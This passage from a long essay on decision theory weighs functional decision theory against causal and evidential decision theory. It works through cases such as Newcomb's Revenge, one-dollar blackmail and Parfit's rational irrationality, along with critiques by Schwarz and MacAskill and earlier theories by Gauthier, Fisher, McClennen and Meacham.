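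In Newcomb's Revenge, everyone should take both boxes, including agents who follow FDT. But agents who would take one box in Newcomb's problem find only $1,000, while those who would take both find $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this kind of case. They mention a mind reader who gives a million dollars to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but set the case aside because it punishes agents for what they do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why this case is less fair than Newcomb's problem, since in both someone gives a million dollars to people she believes to have a certain disposition.

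Newcomb's Revenge differs in that nothing the agent does in it affects what the demon puts in the box, even by FDT's standards. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude the case from their comparison for that reason, but the one-boxer still doesn't get the million dollars. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over her whole life has to count every kind of problem the agent will meet.

Suppose the agent will meet only these two problems, and the predictors never err:

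| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let *n* be the share of her encounters that are Newcomb's problem. The one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in each of these and loses $1,000,000 in each of the others, so it pays better only if

*n* × $999,000 > (1 − *n*) × $1,000,000

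This requires *n* to be more than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched, and that we can't say which disposition gets more utility without knowing more about the world.

A follower of UDT can do this calculation herself. If she initially thinks she is more likely to meet Newcomb's Revenge, the policy with the highest prior expected utility is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski's game trees give the same result if they include both demons. Newcomb's Revenge therefore shows that a theory which always finds the most profitable policy won't always recommend one-boxing, but it doesn't refute Demski's claim that UDT is optimal in such games.

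### How often such problems arise

A commenter replied to Schwarz that problems like Newcomb's are common in real life, while revengeful demons are rare. People constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character. Someone who seems trustworthy gets a large benefit from being trusted and gives up a small benefit by not abusing that trust. The commenter cites Soares, who argued in 2014 that such problems are the norm.

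Yudkowsky and Soares give other everyday examples. In one, an agent can pay $1,000 to vote, and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They say ten followers of CDT would stay at home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote, while ten followers of FDT would vote because they would realise that they all reason alike. In another, an agent values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. A follower of CDT skips today because going won't make her go next week, while a follower of FDT goes because she treats today's decision and next week's as the same decision.

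The voting example is weaker than they suggest. A follower of CDT expects to gain by voting if she thinks the chance that the other nine will vote is above 0.1%, because that chance times $1,000,000 is then more than $1,000. She doesn't need to be convinced that they will vote.

The reply about trust is more persuasive, and nobody has offered an everyday version of Newcomb's Revenge. But that reply shows that being trustworthy is beneficial, and people can be trustworthy without following FDT. Schwarz suspects that Newcomb-like problems seem common only because we assume that people care about nothing except money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity and one another. A hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word will pay the driver even if she follows CDT.

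Schwarz had used this idea to explain why evolution need not have favoured FDT. In his prisoner's dilemma, twins who both confess get five years each, and twins who both stay silent get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse, so a follower of CDT can choose it. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to leave her alone.

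Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one who follows CDT and cares about others. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT. A commenter objected that changing what an agent wants to correct her decisions confuses goals with strategies. The commenter also compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on their code and claimed that only FDT passes them all, but Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

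In the same discussion, Schwarz worked out a case that he found perplexing. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and would normally vote alike, but there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have harmed one of them, in which case the plane should turn back. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that something is wrong. So CDT seems to tell each of them to vote for turning back, and healthy crews would never reach their destination. Schwarz noted that this seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that is fairly easy to set up. Caring more about one another wouldn't help these pilots, because they already want the same thing.

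### An evolutionary test

Noah Topper hoped to settle some of these questions by experiment. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, he had simulated agents play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to the first player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 4 |

The population had 10,000 agents. A third always defected, as followers of CDT would; a third always cooperated; and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other player's type that was right 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperated only if the signal indicated that the other player also followed FDT. In the first generation, they could expect 6.8 points a round, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

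After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removed 1%, favouring low scorers. It also changed the type of 0.1% at random. Followers of FDT came to dominate, even when the signal was only about 65% accurate. They also came to dominate when defectors started with a large majority, but they needed the random changes to start spreading. When the signal was 60% accurate or less, followers of FDT always defected and did as well as followers of CDT.

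In a second experiment, the agents faced a transparent Newcomb problem with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT took over so quickly that starting with no FDT followers made no difference after 200 generations. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three runs out of six.

The second experiment adds little to the argument. One-boxers average 9,910 a round and two-boxers average 1,100, so a program that copies high scorers will produce one-boxers. Two-boxers have never denied this, and a simulation of Newcomb's Revenge would favour them just as strongly.

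The prisoner's dilemma is more informative, but its result depends on assumptions about the signal. One is that nobody can imitate a follower of FDT. If we added a rare type of agent that gave off FDT's signal but always defected, then in the first generation it would get 4 points from defectors, 10 from cooperators, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from followers of FDT. Its average would be 7.8, compared with FDT's 6.8. Another assumption is that followers of FDT know they share a decision function. Any rule whose followers cooperated with one another and defected against everybody else would do equally well here, whatever its philosophical basis.

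Topper says that in this setting FDT can do better than CDT but never worse. This result depends on his agents using the signal to update their beliefs about the other player before they choose. Under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, an agent doesn't discard the possibilities that her observation rules out. She would also take into account the occasions when she misreads another follower of FDT and defects, while the other reads her correctly and cooperates.

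Suppose the signal is 60% accurate and mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong types. In the first generation, cooperating on FDT's signal would raise the average score of FDT's followers from 6.0 to 6.2, so they should do it. But it would raise the defectors' average to 6.4, because FDT's followers would sometimes mistake them for fellow followers. The defectors would then spread faster. So FDT can give its followers the most utility available to them and still spread more slowly than CDT.

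### Whether CDT and EDT would choose FDT

MacAskill holds that every theory does best by its own standard. In his comments on the critique, Demski replies that this does not make the theories equal. He argues that a follower of CDT or EDT who could choose which theory to use in later problems would choose FDT for many of them, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT.

Switching theories works like binding. If a predictor will examine a follower of CDT tonight and she will face transparent Newcomb tomorrow, she should pay up to $979,010 to switch to FDT now, because switching raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. This calculation uses only CDT, so a causal decision theorist can't dismiss it as begging the question. A parent who follows CDT has the same reason to teach her child to take one box, so the calculation also supports the point Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make with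 the story about the daughter.

But the theory she would switch to isn't quite FDT. Like Soares and Fallenstein's program, she would keep using CDT against predictors who have already examined her. She would also want a theory suited to the problems she expects, so if she expected Newcomb's Revenge more often than Newcomb's problem, she would choose to be a two-boxer.

EDT, too, supports switching to FDT only in some cases. A follower of EDT would switch before meeting Parfit's driver. But in the smoking lesion case, switching to FDT means deciding to smoke. If people with the lesion are more likely to switch, she will regard switching as bad news and decline.

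FDT does not endorse itself in every situation either. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, it does so in fair problems. If someone expected to live among people who burn followers of FDT, FDT would recommend that she give it up, provided she could do so in time. Self-endorsement is also a weak test by itself, because a rule that required people to keep following it whatever happened would pass.

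Still, Demski has found a real drawback of CDT and EDT. Their followers can foresee making choices that they would now pay to prevent, even though their goals won't change and they won't make any mistake by their theory's own standards. One commenter on the critique thought it natural to conclude that if CDT recommends building a certain kind of agent, the right act is whatever that agent would do. But that doesn't follow from CDT. On that theory, an engineer should build a one-boxer, and the one-boxer should take both boxes once they have been filled.

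## Rational acts and advantageous dispositions

Most academic critics of FDT judge an agent's dispositions separately from her acts. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. If other people can tell what someone's dispositions are, she may benefit from having a disposition even though she loses by acting on it. These critics therefore see no contradiction in saying that an engineer should build a one-boxer and that the one-boxer should then take both boxes.

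Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that when a disposition is good for us, it can be "rational to cause ourselves to have it, but be irrational to act upon it." He imagines a robber who threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless he unlocks the safe. If Parfit unlocks it, the robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid getting caught. So Parfit takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now useless and that Parfit is in no state to call the police, so he has every reason to leave. While the drug lasts, Parfit beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but these acts are irrational, since the robber is already convinced and they do nothing to persuade him.

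A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that in cases like this the only benefit comes from being *thought* irrational. Schwarz agreed that the reputation helps, but said there is also a sense in which it would be better to be irrational and to have always been so. A predictor who studied such a person would very likely have put the million in the box. Parfit likewise grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't deceive others well enough to get the benefits of a disposition by faking it.

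### A demand for one dollar

In Schwarz's main example, a man called Donald has committed an indiscretion, and a woman called Stormy has found out. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, they both suffer, so he is better off paying. She knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew that he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

Schwarz then makes the choice as stark as he can. The indiscretion would ruin the victim if it became public, and a single payment of $1 will end the matter. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, but she isn't infallible, so she occasionally threatens someone who would refuse. The victim is also rationally certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so he can't deter future blackmailers by refusing. Schwarz's case against FDT runs roughly as follows:

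1. The victim should choose the best of the outcomes that he can still bring about.
2. He has already received the threat, so he can only lose $1 or be ruined.
3. Ruin is much worse than losing $1.
4. So he should pay.
5. According to FDT, he should refuse.
6. So FDT gives the wrong advice.

A follower of FDT rejects the first premise, because she also counts the threats that people who refuse never receive. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only a fraction *m* of those who would refuse. Before anyone receives a threat, the average costs are

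Pay: $1

Refuse: *m* × $100,000

Refusing is cheaper if *m* is below one in 100,000. A commenter argued in 2022 that Schwarz had made a major mistake, because FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that this depends on how fallible she is, and that his objection needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right, but she would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If she threatened even one refuser in a hundred, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, and a follower of FDT would pay the dollar.

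Schwarz calls it insane to refuse to pay, but he admits that this is not much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay, and Schwarz thinks neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

Parfit described a similar case. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. They can read each other's minds well enough that neither can bluff. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed on the beach, so giving in would not lead to slavery. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to keep the coconut and die.

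A defender of FDT could agree with him about some versions of this story. She assesses whole policies, and one policy is to ignore threats until rescuers land and then give in. This would expose her to a little extortion in the last few minutes, but that risk is worth accepting if lapses are at all likely. If lapses were rare enough, the best policy would be to ignore every threat, and she would have to recommend that Parfit refuse to give up his coconut.

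### The victim who may not exist

In 2019 LessWrong users discussed Schwarz's post in a thread called *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. In the best-known reply, a user named dxu wrote that Schwarz relies on an assumption so natural that he hasn't noticed it: once you are in a situation, it doesn't matter how you got there.

To challenge the assumption, dxu imagines a superintelligent alien who gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. No game takes place, but whether you get the money depends on how the game would have gone. One could also tell this story from the point of view of the player in the imaginary game, who suddenly finds himself in a white void with Kasparov across the board and does not know that he is imaginary.

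dxu similarly argues that the description of Blackmail fits both a real victim and one the blackmailer imagines while deciding whether to make a threat. If the victim pays, he is almost certainly real, since people who pay do receive threats. If he refuses, he is very likely imagined, and his refusal helps ensure that the real man is never threatened. So the victim is in effect choosing which of the two to be, and it is better to be the one who refuses.

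Schwarz answered in 2020 in the comments on his blog. He wrote that he does think the circumstances that led to a situation are generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. dxu had admitted that this is intuitively compelling, and Schwarz found no argument against it in dxu's reply. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but didn't agree that it was relevant to rational choice.

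The chess example doesn't supply the missing argument. A causal decision theorist can accept that the alien's prediction depends on how well she plays. If she knew that the alien would study her next month, she would start practising, but once it has made its prediction, nothing she does will change the prize. The example shows that real events can depend on what someone would have done in a situation that never arose, but not that a man who has received a threat should ruin himself because most people like him don't receive one.

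Another participant in the thread considered whether the victim might be a conscious simulation in the blackmailer's mind. As in Bomb, this could give even a follower of CDT a reason to act as FDT recommends. But with the figures above, refusing saves the real man $1 if the victim is simulated and costs $99,999 more than paying if he isn't. Under CDT, the victim should therefore refuse only if he is more than 99.999% sure that he is the simulation. The argument also doesn't apply to a blackmailer who judges the victim by his nervous manner, since this involves no simulation.

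The same participant noticed that dxu's argument doesn't depend on simulations. Without them, the victim has to doubt whether he exists at all, and the participant thought that Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" rules out this doubt. Somebody else accepted the strange conclusion and said that the victim's decision determines whether he ever existed. dxu conceded that it is unclear what it means to think about such hypothetical selves, and suggested asking MIRI.

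### Standards and methods

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill places the dispute in a framework that moral philosophers often use. He points out that we can evaluate things besides acts, such as characters, motives and sets of rules. We can also evaluate something indirectly. For example, some consequentialists hold that the best set of rules is the one with the best consequences, and that an act is right if it conforms to those rules. On their view, a right act may have worse consequences than some alternative.

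He also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are right or rational, whether or not anyone deliberates by it. A decision procedure is a method for deliberating. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, but one who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, yet do more good if she almost never lies and doesn't stop to calculate.

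MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness that assess acts directly. He couldn't tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. Because they argue most often that agents who follow FDT get more utility over their lives, he infers that they are looking for the best decision procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. He therefore thinks that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and that it is odd to compare them as rivals. He also thinks that none of the three is the best procedure for a human being, since his own brain couldn't carry out the calculations that any of them requires and he relies almost entirely on rough heuristics.

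The theories are still rivals, even given MacAskill's distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a blackmail victim should refuse to pay even after the letter arrives, and causal decision theorists say that she should pay. An indirect standard for acts can conflict with a direct one, which is why moral philosophers argue about whether to judge acts by their consequences or by the consequences of rules. But the distinction does weaken the argument from utility, because Yudkowsky and Soares need a premise that connects the success of FDT's followers to a conclusion about which acts are rational.

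MacAskill's alternative is to assess acts and dispositions separately. On the view he calls global expected utility theory, the right act, character or anything else is the one that maximises expected utility. *Global CDT* is the version that measures expected utility as causal decision theorists do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a global causal decision theorist can say that defecting is the right act, at least if the other player would put the money to bad use, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, since other people may be able to tell what she is like and offer her more chances to cooperate. MacAskill thinks this captures what is good in the rationality community's discussions of decision theory, where people pay more attention than academics do to what sort of agent to be.

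In Blackmail, global CDT implies that it is good to become someone who refuses to pay, provided one does so before the blackmailer chooses her victims. Once the threat has arrived, the right act is to pay. The best disposition is then also to pay, because becoming a refuser at that point would bring ruin without preventing anything. Global CDT therefore endorses different dispositions at different times, depending on what each could still cause.

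Demski replied that if we can assess anything we like, we can also assess the output of an algorithm on particular inputs. In MacAskill's Bomb case, it is best for the agent's algorithm to output "Left" when given the facts of that problem, because then the predictor will almost certainly leave no bomb. Demski was puzzled that MacAskill could accept global CDT and still deny that FDT does better from any sensible perspective. He also pointed out that this standard doesn't depend on whether anyone's brain can run FDT, because it concerns the best response to one situation.

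This gives FDT something definite to assess, but MacAskill can accept it without changing his mind about Bomb. He can say that "Left" is the best output for the algorithm to have had, but that taking Left is still the wrong act. Demski also adds the condition that changing the algorithm's output would change what the predictor's copy does. An engineer who writes the program before anyone copies it can change what the copy does. A causal decision theorist would deny that the agent can do so when she is looking at the bomb.

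### Whether the levels should agree

Demski thinks MacAskill's careful distinctions clarify the case for FDT but don't answer it. In his view, the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, the best policy should consist of the best acts, and a theory on which either condition fails is flawed. He isn't sure FDT fully meets this standard, but he thinks CDT and EDT clearly don't.

One can support the standard with an argument that does not rely on intuitions about blackmail or boxes:

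1. An act is rational if the correct way of deliberating leads to it.
2. The correct way of deliberating is the one that best helps the agent get what she wants.
3. For an agent whom others can predict, the way of deliberating that best helps her is one that leads her to refuse threats.
4. So when she receives a threat, it is rational for her to refuse.

The first two premises are much older than FDT. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, attributes similar principles to David Gauthier, whom Parfit was arguing against. These principles are attractive because people deliberate in order to get what they want, and it would be strange if deliberating correctly were a bad way to do that. The agent's situation also supports the conclusion. Her goals have not changed since she adopted her policy, and she allowed for a mistaken threat when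 she adopted it, so she can ask why the threat's arrival should change what she ought to do.

A causal decision theorist will reject the second premise because she thinks agents deliberate correctly when they identify the act with the best effects. Whether it is useful to be someone who deliberates this way is a separate question, and the answer depends on who is observing the agent. Defenders of FDT can't establish the second premise by showing that their way of deliberating is useful, because that is the third premise. So the argument begs the question against anyone who distinguishes rational acts from useful dispositions.

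The second premise is also too strong. In his debate with Heighn, omnizoid imagines a demon who tortures only very rational people. Everyone should agree that being irrational is advantageous in this demon's world. A defender of FDT can limit the premise to fair problems, but must then explain why usefulness determines correctness only in those problems.

She has to narrow it further to deal with Parfit's robber. It is useful for Parfit to be insane, but nobody should conclude that it is rational for him to burn his manuscripts. A follower of FDT needn't say so, because the robber leaves whether or not Parfit burns them. In Blackmail, by contrast, the prediction that someone would refuse usually keeps the blackmailer away. So she could claim that an act is rational if others treat the agent well because they expect *that very act*. This gives sensible results about the robber, but it is so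 close to FDT that nobody who doubts FDT would accept it.

Heighn connects the levels by equating the choice of an act with the choice of what kind of agent to be. But a predictor may respond to an agent's decision procedure long before she acts, so the procedure can have effects that the act doesn't. It also doesn't help to say that a person who is disposed to refuse can't do anything else. Parfit replies to a similar defence that someone could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters here, if nothing but her own desires or dispositions stopped her. A strong disposition may excuse her act, but it doesn't make the act rational.

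Another argument connecting the levels is that CDT itself often recommends becoming a person who refuses threats, and perhaps even coming to believe that refusing is rational. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to an argument of this form. Applied to FDT, the objection is that if CDT is true, FDT is false, since they disagree about which acts are rational, and if CDT is false, it doesn't matter what CDT recommends believing. CDT's recommendation doesn't support FDT in either case. Parfit adds that we can have a practical reason to hold a belief that would benefit us, even without any evidence that it is true.

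Despite Kagan's objection, Demski can still say that a theory is defective if it requires people to abandon it, no matter what it requires them to adopt instead. Parfit considers this kind of complaint when he defends the standard view, on which an act is rational if one can expect it to be best for oneself. He grants that, on this view, someone who can change her dispositions can't always act rationally. If she acquires the useful disposition, she will sometimes act irrationally because of it, and if she doesn't, failing to acquire it was irrational. Parfit thinks she should do the best she can, which is to acquire it.

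The two sides disagree largely over whether this consequence is acceptable or a defect. A commenter on omnizoid's post suggested a way to describe the disagreement without the word "rational". We can ask which act would be most useful in the situation at hand, or which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. In Blackmail, the answer to the first question is to pay, and the answer to the second is to refuse. CDT addresses the first question and FDT something like the second, but neither answer shows which question an agent should ask when the threat arrives. The critics' distinction shows that refusing can be irrational even though refusers do well. To conclude that it is irrational, Schwarz also needs his premise that only outcomes the victim can still bring about matter, which followers of FDT reject.

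### Changing what the agent wants

The distinction leaves the practical problem of how to build an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its twin. Schwarz again proposes keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. He says others have explained this well, and recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

In Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma, the twins serve two years in total if both stay silent and ten otherwise. He says that silence is therefore dominant for Twinky, one of the twins, if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. Strictly, silence is only *weakly* dominant, meaning it is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. Twinky should stay silent if she thinks there is any chance that her clone will, but if she were certain that her clone would confess, she would have no reason to prefer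 either option.

If she cares less than this, her choice depends on what she expects. Suppose that a year of her clone's time matters half as much to her as a year of her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent costs her the equivalent of 1 + ½ = 1.5 years, and confessing, which frees her and gives the clone ten years, costs ½ × 10 = 5. If the clone confesses, staying silent costs 10 and confessing costs 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. With *p* for the probability that her clone stays silent, she should stay silent if

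*p* × 3.5 > (1 − *p*) × 2.5

so *p* has to be above about 42%. A pair of moderately kind clones who expect the worst of each other will both confess and serve five years. Two selfish followers of FDT who know they are running the same procedure would both stay silent and serve one.

In Blackmail, Schwarz relies on pride to make Donald refuse, but Donald needs a great deal of it. Suppose again that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. Donald will refuse a demand for $99,000 if defiance is worth more than $1,000 to him, but he will refuse a demand for $1 only if defiance is worth more than $99,999. If it is worth $50,000, a blackmailer who understood him would ask for just under that amount, and Donald would pay. To be safe from every demand, he must mind submitting at least as much as he minds ruin. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens him anyway, he will be ruined just as a follower of FDT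 would be, though he will be doing what he most wants to do.

Changing what agents care about doesn't mean that a selfish person should cooperate. When a reader asked about the twins, Schwarz said that Twinky, as he first described her, should confess, even though people who stay silent do better.

Schwarz says that his agent who cares about others would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent. He doesn't mind, because he thinks that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. An engineer who did mind could make the agent dislike taking box A enough to give up the $1,000 inside. She would then leave it behind and usually get the million. But if she would give up at most $1,500 to avoid taking box A, and the predictor put $2,000 in it, she would take both boxes again.

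## Earlier theories that FDT resembles

Philosophers were arguing long before FDT that acting on useful dispositions is rational. In his referee report, Schwarz wrote that FDT "closely resembles" two earlier proposals, one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and one in a paper by Justin Fisher. "Neither is mentioned," he added, and asked for an explanation of how FDT relates to them.

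The version that Yudkowsky and Soares posted online supports his claim. They say many people have explored ideas "reminiscent of FDT" and name six of them, including Gauthier. But they cite Gauthier's article "Assure and Threaten" (1994), which presents a changed version of his theory, and their bibliography includes neither *Morals by Agreement* nor Fisher's paper. In the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein cite the same article and also omit Fisher.

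### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. In *Morals by Agreement* he compares two kinds of people who meet in prisoner's dilemmas. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever she expects to benefit her most, so she defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent": others can judge their dispositions better than chance, but not perfectly.

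Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 2/3, mutual defection pays 1/3, and being exploited pays nothing. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind. On average they get

Constrained: 1/3 + *r* × *p*/3 − (1 − *r*) × *q*/3

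Straightforward: 1/3 + *r* × 2*q*/3

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*. If half the population is constrained (*r* = 1/2), *p* must be more than three times *q*.

Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. He then counts an act as rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Parfit and others rejected this second step.

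FDT doesn't contain, in the same form, Gauthier's step from the value of a disposition to the rationality of an act. Soares and Levinstein say in a note that, like CDT and EDT, their theory tells the agent "which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have." They assess an act directly, by what would happen if the agent's algorithm recommended it. But Parfit would ask why those results count in favour of the act, since they include benefits that the act doesn't cause. Defenders of FDT therefore need an argument for their definition of expected utility, as Gauthier did for his inference from dispositions to acts.

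The two theories also recommend different acts. Suppose the other player will cooperate whatever anyone else does. A constrained maximiser cooperates because she expects him to, but Fiona defects because his choice doesn't depend on her decision function. Two constrained maximisers can also cooperate without computing the same function, as long as each can tell what the other is like.

In "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier added that an agent should carry out a plan she has adopted only if she expects to end up at least as well off as if she had never adopted it. Parfit's hitchhiker meets this condition when she pays the driver, since she is still far better off than if she had been left in the desert. But someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had made no threat.

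If we extend this test to the cases in dispute between FDT and its critics, it supports the critics in some and FDT in others. Suppose a man with a policy of refusing blackmail receives a threat by mistake. Without the policy he would have lost $1, and if he sticks to it he will be ruined, so he should pay. Similarly, the agent in Bomb should spend $100 and live. Critics find FDT's advice in these cases insane, and the article that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent supports them. But if a predictor woke a man because he would later saw off his leg, the man still has to do it, as FDT says, provided his years awake were worth more to him than the leg.

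A defender of FDT can point out that Gauthier's later view leaves people open to blackmail. If blackmailers know that a man will abandon his policy when a threat arrives, they have no reason to leave him alone.

### Fisher's critical point

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher says that the theory Gauthier published in the 1980s has important problems, and he develops a version he considers more defensible. He asks which disposition would have served the agent best if she had had it at a "critical point", which in short stories like Newcomb's problem comes before the first events. She acts rationally if she does what that disposition would lead her to do. In Newcomb's problem the critical point comes before the predictor studies her, so on Fisher's theory she should take one box.

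Fisher doesn't think that intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT over the other. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from utility, except that Fisher appeals to how people use a concept rather than to how much utility agents get.

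Fisher's theory also recommends smoking and one-boxing, if we apply it in the obvious way. It recommends smoking because a disposition to smoke wouldn't have given anyone the lesion, and one-boxing because a disposition to take one box would have led the predictor to fill box B. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper thought no single rule could recommend both, but Fisher's does if this reading of it is correct.

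The theories differ when an agent's dispositions form too late to affect the prediction. Suppose the predictor worked out what she would do from the state of the world a century before her birth. She had no dispositions then for the predictor to detect, so a different disposition would not have changed the prediction, unless we also imagine that the world that produced her was different. Under FDT she still takes one box as long as the prediction depends on her decision function. A theory based on dispositions also can't easily reproduce Fiona's cooperation with an alien who independently arrived at FDT.

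Fisher's theory shares two problems with FDT. First, someone must specify where the critical point lies, just as Demski must specify where a decision problem begins. Second, Schwarz presents Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people for being two-boxers, as an objection to the family of theories that includes Fisher's theory and FDT.

### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen reached related conclusions by thinking about people who face several choices in a row. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he considers an agent who foresees that she will no longer want to follow her best plan once she is halfway through it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that she will abandon that plan, so she settles for the best one she would complete. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even though she would choose differently if she considered the later choice by itself.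 In the desert, the sophisticated chooser gets no ride because she knows she won't pay the driver, while the resolute chooser decides to pay and does.

McClennen evaluates plans from the standpoint of someone about to adopt one, and an act is rational because it carries out the plan she adopted. Critics can ask how having made a decision gives her a reason to do something she would otherwise have no reason to do. This objection doesn't apply to FDT, because an agent who follows FDT doesn't need to have made a plan. If she first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are in front of her, she still takes one box, whereas a resolute chooser in that position has no earlier plan to carry out.

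*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) keeps the standard theories and examines what happens when an agent can bind herself. In its example, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve, one at a time, within two minutes. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss ten times as great as the value of the whole apple.

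Each piece is worth taking whatever Eve does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything and almost 1 by stopping after the hundredth piece. She would bind herself to stop if she could. Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek later argued in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each attractive but together lose them money, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

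Arntzenius and colleagues don't blame Eve's theory of choice. They say that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that this inability is not a deficiency. Schwarz describes them as concluding that ideally rational agents need to be able to self-bind, which doesn't fit the second claim.

The apple problem is difficult for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, because their formula has Fiona consider one offer at a time. If she treats the offers as separate decisions, she takes every piece, as Eve does. If she treats them all as the same decision, as she does with her visits to the gym, she compares taking every piece with taking none, and takes none. She does better with the version of FDT that selects a whole policy, because she can choose to take the first hundred pieces and then stop. Even then, no policy is best, because she could always have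 taken one more piece.

### Meacham's cohesive theory

The closest precedent for FDT comes from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), a reply to Arntzenius and colleagues. Meacham attributes to them the "Binding Principle", that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that this principle is false because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and therefore faces a different problem.

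Some critics of FDT say that the hitchhiker should bind herself in the desert if she can. By Meacham's reasoning, that advice doesn't defend what CDT and EDT recommend to a hitchhiker who can't bind herself. But critics need such a defense only if they find that recommendation counterintuitive.

Meacham grants that a theory shouldn't lose marks for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. To show that the results in question aren't of this kind, he constructs a theory that avoids them. He defines a strategy as a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its *cohesive expected utility* is

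$$CoEU(\pi)=\sum_{w} c_0(w:\pi)\cdot u_0(w)$$

where *π* is a strategy, *w* is a way the world might be, *c*<sub>0</sub> stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, and *u*<sub>0</sub> for her initial utilities. The agent finds a strategy that maximises this sum and does what it prescribes for her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, though she needs no willpower or foresight and need not have planned anything.

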